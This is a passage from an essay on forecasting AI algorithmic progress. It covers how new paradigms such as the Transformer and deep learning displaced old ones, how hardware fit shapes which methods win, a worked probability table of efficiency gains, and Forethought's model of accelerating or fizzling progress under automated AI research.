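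The Transformer seems to fit this pattern. Researchers had used attention in translation systems for three years before it appeared, and a plot of the best language-model loss over time shows at most a change of slope when it took over. Some forecasters expect a new architecture to overtake the Transformer in the same way, over about two years, and then to make progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Neural machine translation is a counterexample, because from 2014 it quickly overtook complex hand-designed systems that worked in a completely different way.

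Whether a new method looks smooth or sudden can depend on how much compute is available when it arrives. The Transformer was invented when training runs were small, so its advantage over the LSTM grew over several years as budgets grew. Had it been invented in 2023, most of the 352-fold gain that the MIT team extrapolated for that year could have arrived within a single generation of models. The extrapolation is very uncertain, but Byrnes could use it to answer the argument from history, because a method that scales well would now arrive with far more compute available than the Transformer did, and the change could be more abrupt.

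### How refinements affect the chance of a successor

Work on the current paradigm can also delay the next one. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. One of her examples is the capsule network, an image-recognition design whose operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication.

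This handicap can be large. If engineers have tuned the Transformer to run at 40% of a chip's peak and a rival runs at 10%, the rival has to use a quarter of the arithmetic just to train in the same time. A fourfold gap is realistic, given that AI-written kernels sped up Gated DeltaNet by up to 4.1×. Each new chip or kernel designed around the Transformer raises the standard a rival has to meet, as improvements in optical lithography did for X-ray machines.

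Money and researchers can be as scarce as fast kernels. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls Chollet's claim that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because funding for language models crowded out other approaches. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, presents a choice between spending another trillion dollars on language models and spending it on hybrids. Chollet's figure is a guess, and the success of language models has also brought money into AI that might otherwise have gone to other industries.

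Cheaper computing can also make a neglected paradigm practical, as it did for deep learning in 2012. In the late 1980s, LeCun had trained convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, to read handwritten digits. Larger versions needed more compute than most researchers had. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two NVIDIA graphics cards designed for video games to train a network with 60 million parameters on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five or six days with fast GPU code that Krizhevsky had written. In that year's ImageNet contest, their entry's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

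Chip designers spent years refining graphics cards without neural networks in mind. The cards helped because drawing a scene and running a convolutional network both involve doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. General improvements, such as cheaper memory and more arithmetic per dollar, make a new paradigm easier to try, while improvements that only the Transformer can use make a new paradigm harder to adopt. A forecaster who knows only that computing has become cheaper cannot tell which effect is larger.

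### Putting both into a forecast

Suppose better methods have halved the compute needed for a given result each year. A forecaster who extends this trend over the next six years would predict a total reduction of 2⁶, or 64×.

A second forecaster separates the causes and makes these assumptions:

- Refinements account for 1.5× a year, and the rest of the past trend came from the growing advantage of an earlier change of paradigm, which has now run its course.
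- The remaining refinements can add up to at most 10×. At 1.5× a year, developers reach that limit late in the sixth year.
- A new paradigm has a 6/15, or 40%, chance of arriving within six years, by the Lindy formula with t = 9.
- If one arrives, it multiplies efficiency by either 10 or 100, with equal probability, and the earlier refinements still work.

| Outcome after six years | Probability | Total gain |
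|---|---|---|
| No new paradigm | 60% | 10× |
| New paradigm worth 10× | 20% | 100× |
| New paradigm worth 100× | 20% | 1,000× |

The simple extrapolation of 64× falls between the median gain of 10× and the mean of 226×, and none of the outcomes is close to it. A company deciding how many chips to buy might plan for the median, but a government preparing for dangerous capabilities would care more about the one-in-five chance of 1,000×. If the forecaster thought AGI required a change as large as deep learning, the chance of a new paradigm would fall to 6/22, or 27%.

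Growth in physical compute would multiply all three results by the same amount, unless the new paradigm's advantage grew with scale. The table also leaves out refinements to the new paradigm itself. Their pace is hard to guess from other kinds of software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis of many families of algorithms applied to very large datasets. Almost half of the families had hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter had, on average, doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

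The refinement rate has to exclude gains from past paradigms. The 2024 study's rate of 2.8× a year covers a period that includes the switch to the Transformer, so a forecaster who used that rate for refinements and then added a new paradigm would count paradigm shifts twice. Byrnes's estimate of about 1.3× a year for learning algorithms excludes that switch. It compounds to only about 4.8× over six years, although it also leaves out gains from better data and methods for long texts.

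### Diminishing returns in a published model

Forethought asks what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Its model measures diminishing returns with one number, r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency or equivalent capability each time the total research effort so far doubles:

software level ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Each doubling of the software level therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But doubled efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

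2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress slows down if r is below 1, which Forethought calls a fizzle, and keeps speeding up if r is above 1. In the table, the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Research needed compared with the previous doubling | Time for each of the next four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | 2× | One month each |
| 3 | 1.26× | 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

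Even in the fizzle case, where r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold within a year. With r = 3, the formula implies unlimited progress after about 12 weeks, which is impossible. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches physical limits, but it is very uncertain how far away those limits are. The model therefore represents these limits as a later fall in r, which does not affect the early doublings.

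Forethought bases its estimate of r mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which used the number of researchers as a measure of effort. The central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought also considers whether a shortage of compute for experiments or the length of training runs would prevent an acceleration, and concludes that developers could plausibly work around both.

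This model does not separate refinements from new paradigms. It counts both as software, so r is an average over the mixture of the two that produced past progress. The mixture matters because the model holds the number of chips fixed, while past gains came while compute was growing rapidly. Forethought's later figures for language models are a 21,400-fold gain with growing compute and a 155-fold gain without it. These correspond to 14.4 and 7.3 doublings for the same research effort, so holding compute fixed would cut r by about half. If the same ratio applied to image recognition, r would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and the model would predict a fizzle instead of an acceleration. The correction is probably too large for today's companies, because even with a fixed supply of chips they could run far larger experiments than the 10¹⁸ FLOP behind the lower figure.

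Forethought and Byrnes both describe how progress could become very fast, but they make opposite assumptions about how far an existing paradigm can be refined. Forethought's acceleration can happen within the current paradigm if there are enough ordinary improvements to keep r above 1. If Byrnes is right that developers soon get close to a paradigm's ceiling, r would fall early and progress from automated research on language models would slow down. Sudden progress would then require a different kind of AI.
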